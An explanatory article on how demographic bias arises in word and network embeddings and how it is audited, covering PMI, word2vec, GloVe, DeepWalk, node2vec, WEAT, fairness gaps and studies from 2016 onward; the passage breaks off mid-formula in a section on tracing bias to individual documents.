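# Demographic bias in word and graph embeddings, and how it is audited

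## How words and network members become vectors, and what bias in them means

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, a text or a member of a network. A program learns the numbers from data so that words with similar uses, or people with similar contacts, get similar vectors. Search engines, recommendation services and programs that match applicants to jobs compute with these vectors instead of with the words or people. Embeddings have demographic bias when their numbers reflect gender, race, age or other group memberships. For example, the vector for "nurse" may be closer to "she" than to "he", and a person's vector in a social network may be enough to infer their ethnicity even though nobody entered it.

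Researchers first measured such traces in word vectors in 2016, and have since looked for them in social networks, databases of facts and the models that turn whole documents into vectors. An audit measures the traces and, where a system uses the vectors to make decisions, how those decisions affect the people they are about. The simplest kind of word vector, a row of counts, makes it easiest to see how the traces get in.

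### Counting neighbours

Word vectors are based on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, now called the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty", words that also occur near "spinach" and "chard", will guess that it is a leafy green vegetable. A program can do something similar by counting how often other words appear within, say, four places to the left or right of each word. The row of counts for a word is a vector for that word. In Wikipedia, for example, "cherry" has "pie" near it 442 times and "computer" twice, while "digital" has "pie" near it 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times.

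The usual measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of the vector a. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. On the Wikipedia counts for five neighbours ("computer", "data", "result", "pie" and "sugar"), the cosine is 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry" and 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital". "Strawberry" is much rarer than "cherry" and appears near "pie" only 60 times, but the cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors and compares only the proportions of their counts.

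Raw counts have a defect, which is that nearly every word occurs often near "the". Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought into the study of language, corrects for it. PMI compares how often a word w and a neighbour c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ] = log [ #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ]

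Here #(w, c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) are the total counts for the word and the neighbour, and |D| is the total number of pairs. A positive value means the two occur together more often than expected by chance, and a negative value means they do so less often.

Suppose a small invented corpus contains 150 pairs of an occupation and a pronoun. The PMI values use natural logarithms.

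| Occupation | Near "she" | Near "he" | Total | PMI with "she" | PMI with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| engineer | 10 | 50 | 60 | −0.88 | 0.33 |
| teacher | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 150 | | |

The PMI of "nurse" and "she" is log(30 × 150 / (40 × 60)) = log 1.875 = 0.63, and that of "nurse" and "he" is log(10 × 150 / (40 × 90)) = log 0.417 = −0.88. For "engineer", the PMI is log 0.417 = −0.88 with "she" and log 1.389 = 0.33 with "he". "Teacher" occurs near "he" and "she" in a ratio of three to two, the same as the average word in this corpus, so both its PMI values are zero. PMI corrects for this overall imbalance, so an occupation does not get a positive PMI with "he" merely because the corpus mentions men more often than women.

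Practitioners often replace all negative values with zero, partly because a pair that never occurs would otherwise have a PMI of minus infinity. This "positive PMI" works well in tests of word similarity, but in the example it would erase the two values of −0.88, which show, among other things, that "engineer" is rare near "she". A choice made for convenience can therefore change the result of an audit.

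### word2vec and GloVe

For a vocabulary of 189,533 words, a full table of counts has about 36 billion cells, most of them empty. Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* got a vocabulary of this size from the English Wikipedia after dropping rare words. The methods that made word vectors popular compress the information in such a table into a few hundred numbers per word.

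The best known is word2vec, a family of methods from Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) reported good vectors from 1.6 billion words of text in less than a day of computing. The most relevant variant here, skip-gram, starts by giving every word two vectors of random numbers, one for when it is at the centre of a window and one for when it is a neighbour. The program then moves the window through the text and adjusts the vectors so that each word predicts its neighbours better. Doing this exactly would mean comparing every word with the whole vocabulary at every step. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced that comparison with negative sampling, which needs less computation. For each pair that occurs in the text, the program draws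 k random words as false neighbours, with k between 2 and 20 depending on the size of the corpus. It then raises the dot product of the real pair and lowers the dot products of the false ones.

Nothing in this procedure mentions PMI, yet PMI is what comes out. Levy and Goldberg proved that if the vectors are long enough, the training reaches its optimum when

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

for every pair. In the invented corpus, with k = 5, the dot product of "nurse" with "she" would be 0.63 − 1.61 = −0.98, and with "he" −2.48. The subtraction of log k affects both alike, so the distance of 1.50 between "she" and "he" stays exactly as it was in the counts. Real vectors are too short for a perfect fit. At k = 5, Levy and Goldberg found word2vec 39% away from the best possible value of its objective with 100 numbers per word, and 7% away with 1,000. The training also tolerates larger errors on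 rare pairs than on frequent ones, so one should expect the vectors of uncommon words, many personal names among them, to follow the text less closely.

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), a rival method from Stanford University, works directly on the table of counts. It is based on ratios between the probabilities of words occurring near each other. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is about twelve times as likely near "steam" as near "ice". "Water" and "fashion" don't distinguish the two, so their ratios are close to 1. GloVe fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words, plus an offset for each word, is as close as possible to the logarithm of the number of times they occur near each other. The offsets can absorb how frequent each word is. The dot product of the vector for "solid" with the difference between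 the vectors for "ice" and "steam" then approximates the logarithm of the ratio for "solid".

The same calculation can be done with "she" and "he" in place of "ice" and "steam". In the invented corpus, "nurse" makes up 30 of the 60 pairs with "she" and 10 of the 90 pairs with "he". The ratio of these two shares is 4.5, and its logarithm is again 1.50. The logarithm is −1.20 for "engineer" and 0 for "teacher". The line from "he" to "she" is therefore a scale for occupations, and much of the research on gender in word vectors measures positions on that scale or tries to remove it.

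The same arithmetic produces the results that made word vectors famous. Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "Madrid", subtracted "Spain" and added "France". The result was closer to "Paris" than to any other word, though nobody had given the program a list of capitals. Training links "Paris" to "France" in the same way it links "nurse" to "she", and it cannot distinguish useful regularities from stereotypes. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* that the table for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so every association in it comes from particular texts.

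### Walks through a network

A social network consists of members (nodes) and the links between them. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) turns a network into sentences. It takes several random walks from each node, moving at every step to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current node. It then treats the nodes visited on each walk, in order, as a sentence in which each node is a word, and runs skip-gram on the result. Perozzi and colleagues justified applying a language method to networks on the grounds that word frequencies in text and node frequencies in random walks have similarly shaped distributions, in which a few items make up most of the total.

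In text, two words get similar vectors because writers use them in similar contexts. In a network, a member's context depends on who has links to whom, and people tend to link to others of their own group, a tendency called homophily. Suppose a network has equally many women and men, and everybody has ten friends, eight of them of the same gender. A random step from a woman then leads to another woman with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 by chance. If all women are treated as one "word" and all men as another, the PMI of woman with woman is log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47, and that of woman with man is log(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92. After two steps, the probability of reaching a woman falls to 0.68, and the PMI to 0.31. When co-occurrences are counted over a window of ten steps, the PMI is 0.14 for the same gender and −0.16 for different genders. The association with gender weakens with distance but does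 not vanish, even though the program is given no information about gender.

Treating nodes as words in this way is more than a loose analogy. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, proved that, as the walks get longer, the ratio inside the PMI formula settles at a value that depends only on the links and the size of the window. For a window of one step, the dot product of the vectors for nodes i and j tends to

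log [ vol(G) · A(i, j) / (d(i) · d(j)) ] − log b

where A(i, j) is the strength of the link between the two, d(i) and d(j) are the total strengths of each node's links, vol(G) is the sum of these totals over the network, and b is the number of false neighbours. This is Levy and Goldberg's result with links in the place of counts. The proof assumes a connected network in which links run both ways, and vectors long enough for a perfect fit.

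The method node2vec (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) lets the user steer the walk. When the walk has just moved from node t to node v, node2vec multiplies the chance of returning to t by 1/p and the chance of moving to a node with no link to t by 1/q. It leaves the chance of moving to a node linked to t unchanged. With p = q = 1, node2vec is the same as DeepWalk. The settings affect what kind of similarity the vectors record. On a network of the 77 characters of *Les Misérables*, with links between characters who appear together, q = 0.5 produced clusters that matched the novel's subplots. With q = 2, the clusters matched roles instead, grouping characters who connect subplots separately from marginal figures. Walks with a low q, which move outward more often, would presumably capture more about demographic groups, since a group is a kind of community. Tuning for accuracy may also favour a low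 q. On BlogCatalog, a social network of bloggers, the best predictions of the bloggers' interests came with q = 0.25, the lowest value that Grover and Leskovec tried.

### Graph neural networks and text embedding models

A graph neural network (GNN) also computes a vector for each node, but it uses the node's attributes, such as a person's age or interests, as well as its position. In each layer, the GNN combines a node's vector with an average or weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors and passes the result through a learned function. After two layers, a node's vector also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. Averaging can make group membership easier to detect. Suppose that in the network of the last example 60% of the women and 40% of the men follow a certain page, and that their choices are otherwise independent. Whether one person follows the page is a weak indicator of gender, because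 the averages for women and men are only 0.4 standard deviations apart. The share of that person's ten friends who follow it is a better indicator, with averages 0.8 standard deviations apart, because averaging reduces individual variation more than it reduces the difference between the groups. This is one way a GNN can "inherit or exacerbate" the bias of its data, as *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) puts it.

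Text embedding models extend the idea from words to passages. word2vec and GloVe give "mouse" a single vector, whether the text is about rodents or computers. Later language models such as BERT compute a vector for each word from the sentence around it. A text embedding model combines these vectors into one for a whole sentence or document, often by averaging them. Its developers typically train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, raising the similarity of real pairs and lowering that of random ones, much as negative sampling does for words. A recruiter's program can then rank CVs by the cosine between each CV's vector and the job advertisement's. A first name or pronoun anywhere in a CV can shift the whole document's vector. An auditor has no table in which to look up "nurse" and "she", and so has to look for the shift by changing the name and comparing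 the scores.

### Leakage and the two fairness gaps

The sensitive attribute is the group membership whose influence an audit examines. In the datasets that Qian and colleagues reviewed, it is gender for German credit records, race for bail decisions, age for credit payment defaults, and region or nationality for social networks.

An auditor can test whether vectors contain the attribute by trying to predict it from them. The auditor trains a classifier on the vectors of people whose group is known, applies it to other people's vectors, and compares its accuracy with that of guessing. Leakage is the degree to which the classifier succeeds. If half the members of a network are women and a classifier identifies the gender of 85% of members correctly, the vectors leak gender. Deleting the gender column from the data does not prevent this. DeepWalk never used such a column, and Perozzi and colleagues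 recommended its vectors because very simple classifiers can use them to predict labels not used in training. They had in mind labels such as bloggers' interests, but classifiers can predict gender in the same way.

Leakage concerns what somebody could do with the vectors. Two further measures concern what a system does with them. Write ŷ = 1 for a favourable prediction, y = 1 for a person who truly merits it, and s = 0 or 1 for the group. Then, in the notation of Qian and colleagues,

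statistical parity gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

equal opportunity gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

The statistical parity gap is the difference between the rates at which the two groups receive the favourable prediction. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference calculated only among people who merit that prediction. In the following invented case, 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and two programs, A and B, choose whom to invite.

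| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | |
| Program A invites, of all applicants | 36 of 100 (36%) | 52 of 100 (52%) | statistical parity: 16 points |
| Program A invites, of the suitable | 32 of 40 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | equal opportunity: 0 |
| Program B invites, of all applicants | 44 of 100 (44%) | 44 of 100 (44%) | statistical parity: 0 |
| Program B invites, of the suitable | 36 of 40 (90%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | equal opportunity: 20 points |

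Each program is fair by one measure and unfair by the other. Even a program that never made a mistake would have a statistical parity gap of 20 points here, because more of the men are suitable. Those who prefer statistical parity reply that suitability is itself a judgement, and if past employers underrated women, an equal opportunity gap based on their judgements can hide that bias. Both formulas take the absolute value, so the gap alone does not show which group loses. Both also compare only two groups. For more than two, *CrossWalk* (Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues, 2021) uses the variance between groups in the share of favourable decisions or of correct predictions.

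An intrinsic audit examines the vectors themselves, while an extrinsic audit examines the decisions of a system built on them. The terms come from the general testing of embeddings, where Pennington and colleagues had already used the phrase "intrinsic quality" for word vectors. Measuring leakage is an intrinsic audit, and so is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares cosines between sets of words. The two fairness gaps are extrinsic measures. An intrinsic audit takes little work, and its result holds for the vectors regardless of what is built on them. However, it cannot establish that anyone will be worse off, because a system may not use the part of the vector that carries gender. An extrinsic audit measures effects on people more directly, but its result holds for only one system and one task, and a new threshold for invitations can change it even if the vectors stay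 the same.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Much disagreement about these measurements comes from the word "bias" itself, which writers use for at least three things. (Two further uses are purely technical: the offsets in GloVe are "bias terms" and node2vec's steered walk is a "biased" walk, and neither has anything to do with demographic groups.)

Bias can mean a statistical association, such as the one between "nurse" and "she" in the invented corpus, which PMI measures. In this sense "mother" is also biased towards "she", though no one would want to correct that. Most intrinsic audits measure this kind of bias, and showing that a given association is objectionable requires a further argument.

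Bias can also mean a departure from the facts, which an auditor can detect only with information from outside the corpus. In the example, three quarters of the pronouns near "nurse" are "she". This is accurate if women make up three quarters of the nurses in the society that produced the texts. If women make up half, the corpus overstates their share. If they make up nine tenths, the corpus understates it, even though the association looks like a stereotype.

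Bias can also mean harm to people, as when a system withholds jobs, loans or information from members of a group, or presents them in a demeaning way. An accurate association can still cause harm. Suppose a search program associates engineering with men, and so ranks a qualified woman below equally qualified men for an engineering post because her CV contains "she". Most engineers are men, so the association is true of the group, but she loses the interview because of it. An inaccurate vector can also be harmless. A badly distorted vector for "nurse" hurts nobody in a program that sorts weather reports. Whether an effect is harmful, and to whom, is a moral judgement about a particular use, and it can't be calculated from the vectors alone.

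## The first measurements, 2016–2017

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined word vectors that many programs already used. Google had trained word2vec on news articles and released a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. One might have hoped for little gender bias in these vectors, because professional journalists wrote many of the articles. For most experiments, Bolukbasi and colleagues kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases and scaled every vector to length 1. Ben Schmidt had described gender bias in word vectors in a 2015 blog post, but Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the bias with people's judgements.

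The vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", since it reflects all the contexts in which the word occurs. Simply counting phrases would have misleadingly suggested that nursing is a male occupation, because "male nurse" is several times as frequent in text as "female nurse". Writers tend not to state a person's gender when it is the expected one.

### Analogies

The analogy in the paper's title comes from the same arithmetic that gives "Paris" for "Madrid", "Spain" and "France". To complete "a is to b as c is to x", the program computes b − a + c and looks for the word x with the largest

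cos(x, b − a + c)

For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x", the answer was "homemaker".

Anyone who asks this question has already picked a word they suspect. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also let the program search for whole pairs of words, giving it only "she" and "he". It scored each pair x and y by

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

A pair scores highly if the step from y to x points the same way as the step from "he" to "she". The limit on the distance between x and y keeps the two words related in meaning. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 1 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Without the limit, the best partner for most words would be an extreme word such as "her".

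Ten crowd workers in the United States judged whether each of the 150 best pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. A majority accepted 72 pairs as appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and called 29 stereotyped. All ten saw a stereotype in "midwife" and "doctor", and nine did in "sewing" and "carpentry". The other 49 pairs, "pink" and "red" among them, fell into neither group. The paper counts five votes out of ten as a majority, but the ratings in its appendix give 38 stereotyped pairs at that threshold, and 29 only if six votes are required.

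### The answer that the software excludes

Standard analogy software never returns a word that was in the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational* and asked the best-known analogy questions again, using the same Google News vectors.

| Question | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
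| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

An invented example shows why the input word usually ranks first. Suppose the cosine between "man" and "woman" is 0.75, and "doctor" is equally close to both. The step from "man" to "woman" then has length √(2 − 2 × 0.75) = 0.71 and is at right angles to "doctor". Adding it to "doctor" gives a vector whose cosine with "doctor" is 1/√1.5 = 0.82. "Nurse" would rank above "doctor" only if its cosine with the new vector were higher than that.

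The software excludes the question's own words from its answers, which makes sense when the right answer has to be a new word, such as a capital city or "queen". When Nissim and colleagues lifted this restriction, accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program gave answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". But for "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the unbiased answer is arguably "doctor", which the restriction rules out. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the exclusion in an appendix. Their search for pairs has the same limitation, because a word paired with itself has no difference to compare.

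The search also depends heavily on its settings. With the original settings, it completes "man is to doctor as woman is to x" with "midwife". Lowering the distance limit from 1 to 0.9 changes the answer to "nurse", and lowering it to 0.8 changes it to "doctors". Searching the 100,000 most frequent words instead of the top 50,000 gives "gynecologist", which the original search excluded because it ranks 51,839th.

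People's expectations can distort the results further. In 2019, Thomas Manzini and colleagues published a paper titled "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police". Nissim and colleagues found that Manzini's team had accidentally reversed the query, and the team confirmed this. The program had returned "police" for "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to x". Later versions of the paper corrected the query but took some answers from far down the list, one from an average position of 7,172.

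Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but object to using analogies as evidence of them. "Nurse" may well be the closest of the permitted words, but the analogy doesn't show how much closer "doctor" was.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues had a more robust measurement, which compares positions directly and needs no excluded words. The line from "he" to "she" works as a scale for occupations, but single pairs of words are unreliable. "Man", for example, can mean humanity, and it also occurs in "oh man!" and "man the station". So they used ten pairs: "she" and "he", "her" and "his", "woman" and "man", "Mary" and "John", "herself" and "himself", "daughter" and "son", "mother" and "father", "gal" and "guy", "girl" and "boy", and "female" and "male". They subtracted the male vector from the female one in each pair and applied principal component analysis,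 which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. One line accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than any line does for ten random vectors. They called this line the gender direction, g.

The gender direction depends somewhat, but not heavily, on the words used to compute it. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) used GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia to compute one direction from gendered word pairs and another from ten common women's names and ten common men's names. The cosine between the two directions was 0.81.

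A word's position on the gender direction is the dot product of its vector with g. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the simpler line between "she" and "he" to compare the vectors with people's views of occupations. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protégé and philosopher. Ten crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the positions was 0.51, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rank correlation between positions in the Google News vectors and in GloVe vectors trained on web pages was 0.81, so the pattern isn't peculiar to one corpus or training method.

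To summarise the bias of a whole vocabulary, Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the size of the cosine with g over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

direct bias = mean over w in N of |cos(w, g)|

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" (2016) reports an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.08 between 327 occupation words and a gender direction, and concludes that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But the average for two random directions in 300 dimensions is about 0.05, so the typical occupation leans only modestly toward one gender, and the striking cases are the occupations with the most extreme scores.

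Two words that ought to be neutral can also be close to each other because of gender. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and both "receptionist" and "softball" lean towards "she". To measure this indirect bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along g, rescaled the remainders w′ and v′ to length 1, and calculated what share of the original similarity had disappeared:

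β(w, v) = (w · v − w′ · v′) / (w · v)

Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball", but −1% for "pitcher" and "softball", which are related because softball has pitchers. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated these shares by subtracting the gender component from each vector. They used the same subtraction to remove gender from the vectors of neutral words, a method now known as hard debiasing.

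They also described how such vectors could do harm. Carnegie Mellon University's directory had 127 graduate student pages that were nearly identical except for the names. If a search engine used the vectors to rank these pages for a query about computer science students, it could put John's page above Mary's, because computing terms are closer to male names. They did not test this on a search engine.

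### The Word Embedding Association Test

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the vectors with opinions that people state openly. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) compared them with associations that people may not be aware of. Psychologists measure these with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. Participants sort words as fast as they can. In one round, they give the same response to flowers and pleasant words, and a different response to insects and unpleasant words. In another round, the pairing is reversed. Most people are faster in the first, and psychologists take the difference in response times as a measure of the association's strength.

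The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines in place of response times. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, of equal size, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the flower test, X contains flowers, Y insects, A pleasant words and B unpleasant ones. The association score of a single word w is its average cosine with A minus its average cosine with B:

s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

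The effect size d is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all target words:

d = [ mean over x in X of s(x, A, B) − mean over y in Y of s(y, A, B) ] / standard deviation over w in X and Y of s(w, A, B)

Its maximum is 2. For the permutation test, one adds up the scores in X and subtracts the sum of those in Y:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum over x in X of s(x, A, B) − sum over y in Y of s(y, A, B)

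The test then pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and calculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger S than the original split. A low p-value means that a random split of the same words would rarely separate them as well.

This invented example is small enough to work by hand. Let A contain "she" = (1, 0) and "woman" = (0.8, 0.6), and let B contain "he" = (0, 1) and "man" = (0.6, 0.8). The targets are two occupations in X and two in Y. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is their dot product.

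| Target | Vector | Average cosine with A | Average cosine with B | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| receptionist (X) | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.780 | 0.036 | 0.744 |
| nurse (X) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.948 | 0.540 | 0.408 |
| engineer (Y) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.540 | 0.948 | −0.408 |
| plumber (Y) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.036 | 0.780 | −0.744 |

The cosine of "nurse" is 0.96 with "she" and 0.936 with "woman" (0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6), for an average of 0.948. Its cosines with "he" and "man" are 0.28 and 0.8, for an average of 0.54. The score is the difference, 0.948 − 0.54 = 0.408.

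The average score is 0.576 in X and −0.576 in Y, a difference of 1.152. The four scores average zero, so their standard deviation is √((0.744² + 0.408² + 0.408² + 0.744²) / 4) = 0.6. The effect size is therefore 1.152 / 0.6 = 1.92, close to the maximum.

For the permutation test, S is 1.152 − (−1.152) = 2.304. Four words can be divided into an X and a Y of two words each in only six ways, and the other five give 0.672, 0, 0, −0.672 and −2.304. None of these is larger than the real value, but a random division has a one in six chance of being the real one. Four words are therefore too few to establish anything, however large d is. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) makes the general point that a large effect size does not guarantee statistical significance. Two sets of eight words, the size Caliskan and colleagues often used, allow 12,870 divisions.

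The effect size d measures how cleanly two sets of words separate, regardless of the size of the gap between them in the vector space. If all four scores in the example were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and d would still be 1.92.

### What WEAT found

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from earlier psychological studies so that they could not choose words to suit the result. They used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text and repeated the tests with the Google News vectors. The p-values in the table are rounded up.

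| Association tested | IAT, d | GloVe, d | GloVe, p | Google News, d | Google News, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 0.001 | 1.89 | 0.0001 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| European American names with pleasant, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 | 0.01 |
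| Young people's names with pleasant, old people's names with unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.57 |

They also used names from a hiring experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. CVs with European American names were 50% more likely to bring an interview. In the GloVe vectors, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with d = 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. This is consistent with the idea that such associations influence employers, but it isn't direct evidence, because closeness to pleasant words is only a proxy for an interview invitation.

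Some of these results are more robust than others. The age effect disappeared in the Google News vectors, which Caliskan and colleagues attributed to the small number of names and their rarity in that corpus. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, later trained several kinds of vectors on the same text, the English Wikipedia. With GloVe, all the tests on African American names gave effects between 1.16 and 1.40, and the age test gave 1.17. With CBOW, a variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, and with fastText, which also uses parts of words, none of these effects was significant, and most were slightly negative. So the results can depend on the training method as well as the text. The association of male names with career was stable, at 1.75 to 1.83 with all three methods.

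Even that result depends on which names are in the test. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, reproduced it with the original eight male and eight female names and longer lists of words for work and family. When they replaced the sixteen names with a much larger set from a baby-name website, the difference between male and female names mostly disappeared. The original names are all common ones, such as John and Amy, and may not be representative of names in general.

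Sutton and colleagues also found that African American names were closer to words for positive emotions than to words for negative ones, but European American names were closer still. A WEAT effect always compares two groups, so an effect of 1.41 does not mean that African American names are closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones.

WEAT and IAT effect sizes are not directly comparable. The WEAT score of 1.81 for career and family does not mean that web text is two and a half times as biased as the people who scored 0.72 on the IAT. The IAT's standard deviation and p-value describe variation in people's responses, while WEAT's describe variation between words. The text also comes from an uncontrolled mixture of writers who represent no particular population. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) points out that WEAT measures openly held opinions and unconscious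 associations together, since people's writing contains both.

### Occupations and labour statistics

To check whether the gender associations of occupations match the facts, Caliskan and colleagues used a variant of the association score, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test. It divides each word's score by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the attribute words:

s(w, A, B) = [ mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b) ] / standard deviation over x in A and B of cos(w, x)

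For 50 occupations, they compared this score with the share of women among American workers in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.90. For first names that both women and men have, the score's correlation with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. The vectors contain much accurate information about who does which job. However, the correlation does not show whether they exaggerate the differences, because it would be the same if every occupation's score were twice as far from the middle as the statistics justify.

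Sutton and colleagues repeated the comparison with British statistics for 62 occupations and found a weaker correlation, 0.57. They used different vectors, trained on Wikipedia and newswire text. "Secretary" was among the ten or so occupations most associated with men, presumably because newswire often reports on secretaries of state. Each word has only one vector, so the same vector represents both the office worker and the minister.

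The associations also appeared in Google Translate. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", and the system translated two Turkish sentences containing it as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a draft of the *Science* paper, reported a test of all 50 occupations. The translations used "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender association of the word vectors predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. The translation system could show the same pattern without using these particular vectors, since both were trained on human text.

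### What followed from the findings

Caliskan and colleagues concluded that human biases leave recoverable traces in ordinary language, and that a program that learns language well enough to use it will pick them up too. They had reproduced every IAT result they tried, and suggested that all implicit human biases may be reflected in the statistics of language. They also proposed a new starting point for psychology, in which researchers would rule out that a person was merely repeating regularities absorbed with the language before attributing a prejudiced decision to explicit beliefs or to an institution. Their data cannot show that people acquire prejudice this way, because writers may put into text what they learned elsewhere, and the vectors would look the same.

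The two groups disagreed about the remedy. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that gender associations can be useful statistics in some applications, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality and using their debiased vectors. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues called this "fairness through blindness". They argued that bias and meaning are the same thing in a word vector, and that removing an association also removes information. A program that judges job applicants should not associate engineering with men, but a historian's program that estimates from old advertisements how many women worked as engineers needs that association. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues preferred to leave the vectors alone and set rules for what a system may do with them.

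## Tracing the bias to documents and to society, 2018–2025

The first measurements showed that word vectors contain stereotypes, but not where the stereotypes come from. Society shapes what people write, and a training program then turns their writing into vectors. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues studied the first step in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), which compared a century of American text with the census. Brunet and colleagues studied the second step in 2019 by estimating how much each article in a newspaper archive adds to a measured bias. In 2025, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan studied the first step again in *Nature*, using the stereotype that women at work are younger than men, which has no counterpart in the census.

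### The contribution of one document

Brunet and colleagues call the contribution of a document p its differential bias:

Δ_p B = B(w) − B(w̃)

Here w is the set of vectors trained on the whole corpus, w̃ is the set trained without document p, and B is any measure that turns a set of vectors into a single number. The study used the WEAT effect size as B. A positive difference B(w) − B(w̃) means that document p raises the measured bias.

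The researchers estimated each document's effect on the embedding's bias with influence functions, a statistical technique that predicts how a fitted model would change if part of its data changed. This required only one training run. Measuring the effects directly would have meant deleting each document in turn, retraining and comparing the results, which would have taken 1.4 million runs for the larger of their two corpora, a collection of 1,412,846 *New York Times* articles.

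Training adjusts the vectors to minimize the total error. Deleting an article changes the error slightly, which moves the minimum. One can use the slope and curvature of the new error at the old minimum to estimate how far it moves. A steeper slope or gentler curvature means a larger shift. This estimate is difficult because the table of curvatures needs a row and a column for every fitted number. GloVe fitted two vectors of 200 numbers and two offsets for each of 213,687 words, so the table would have about 86 million rows and as many columns.

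Brunet and colleagues made it manageable by holding part of the model fixed. In GloVe, the error for word i is

sum over j of f(X_ij) · (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X_ij)²

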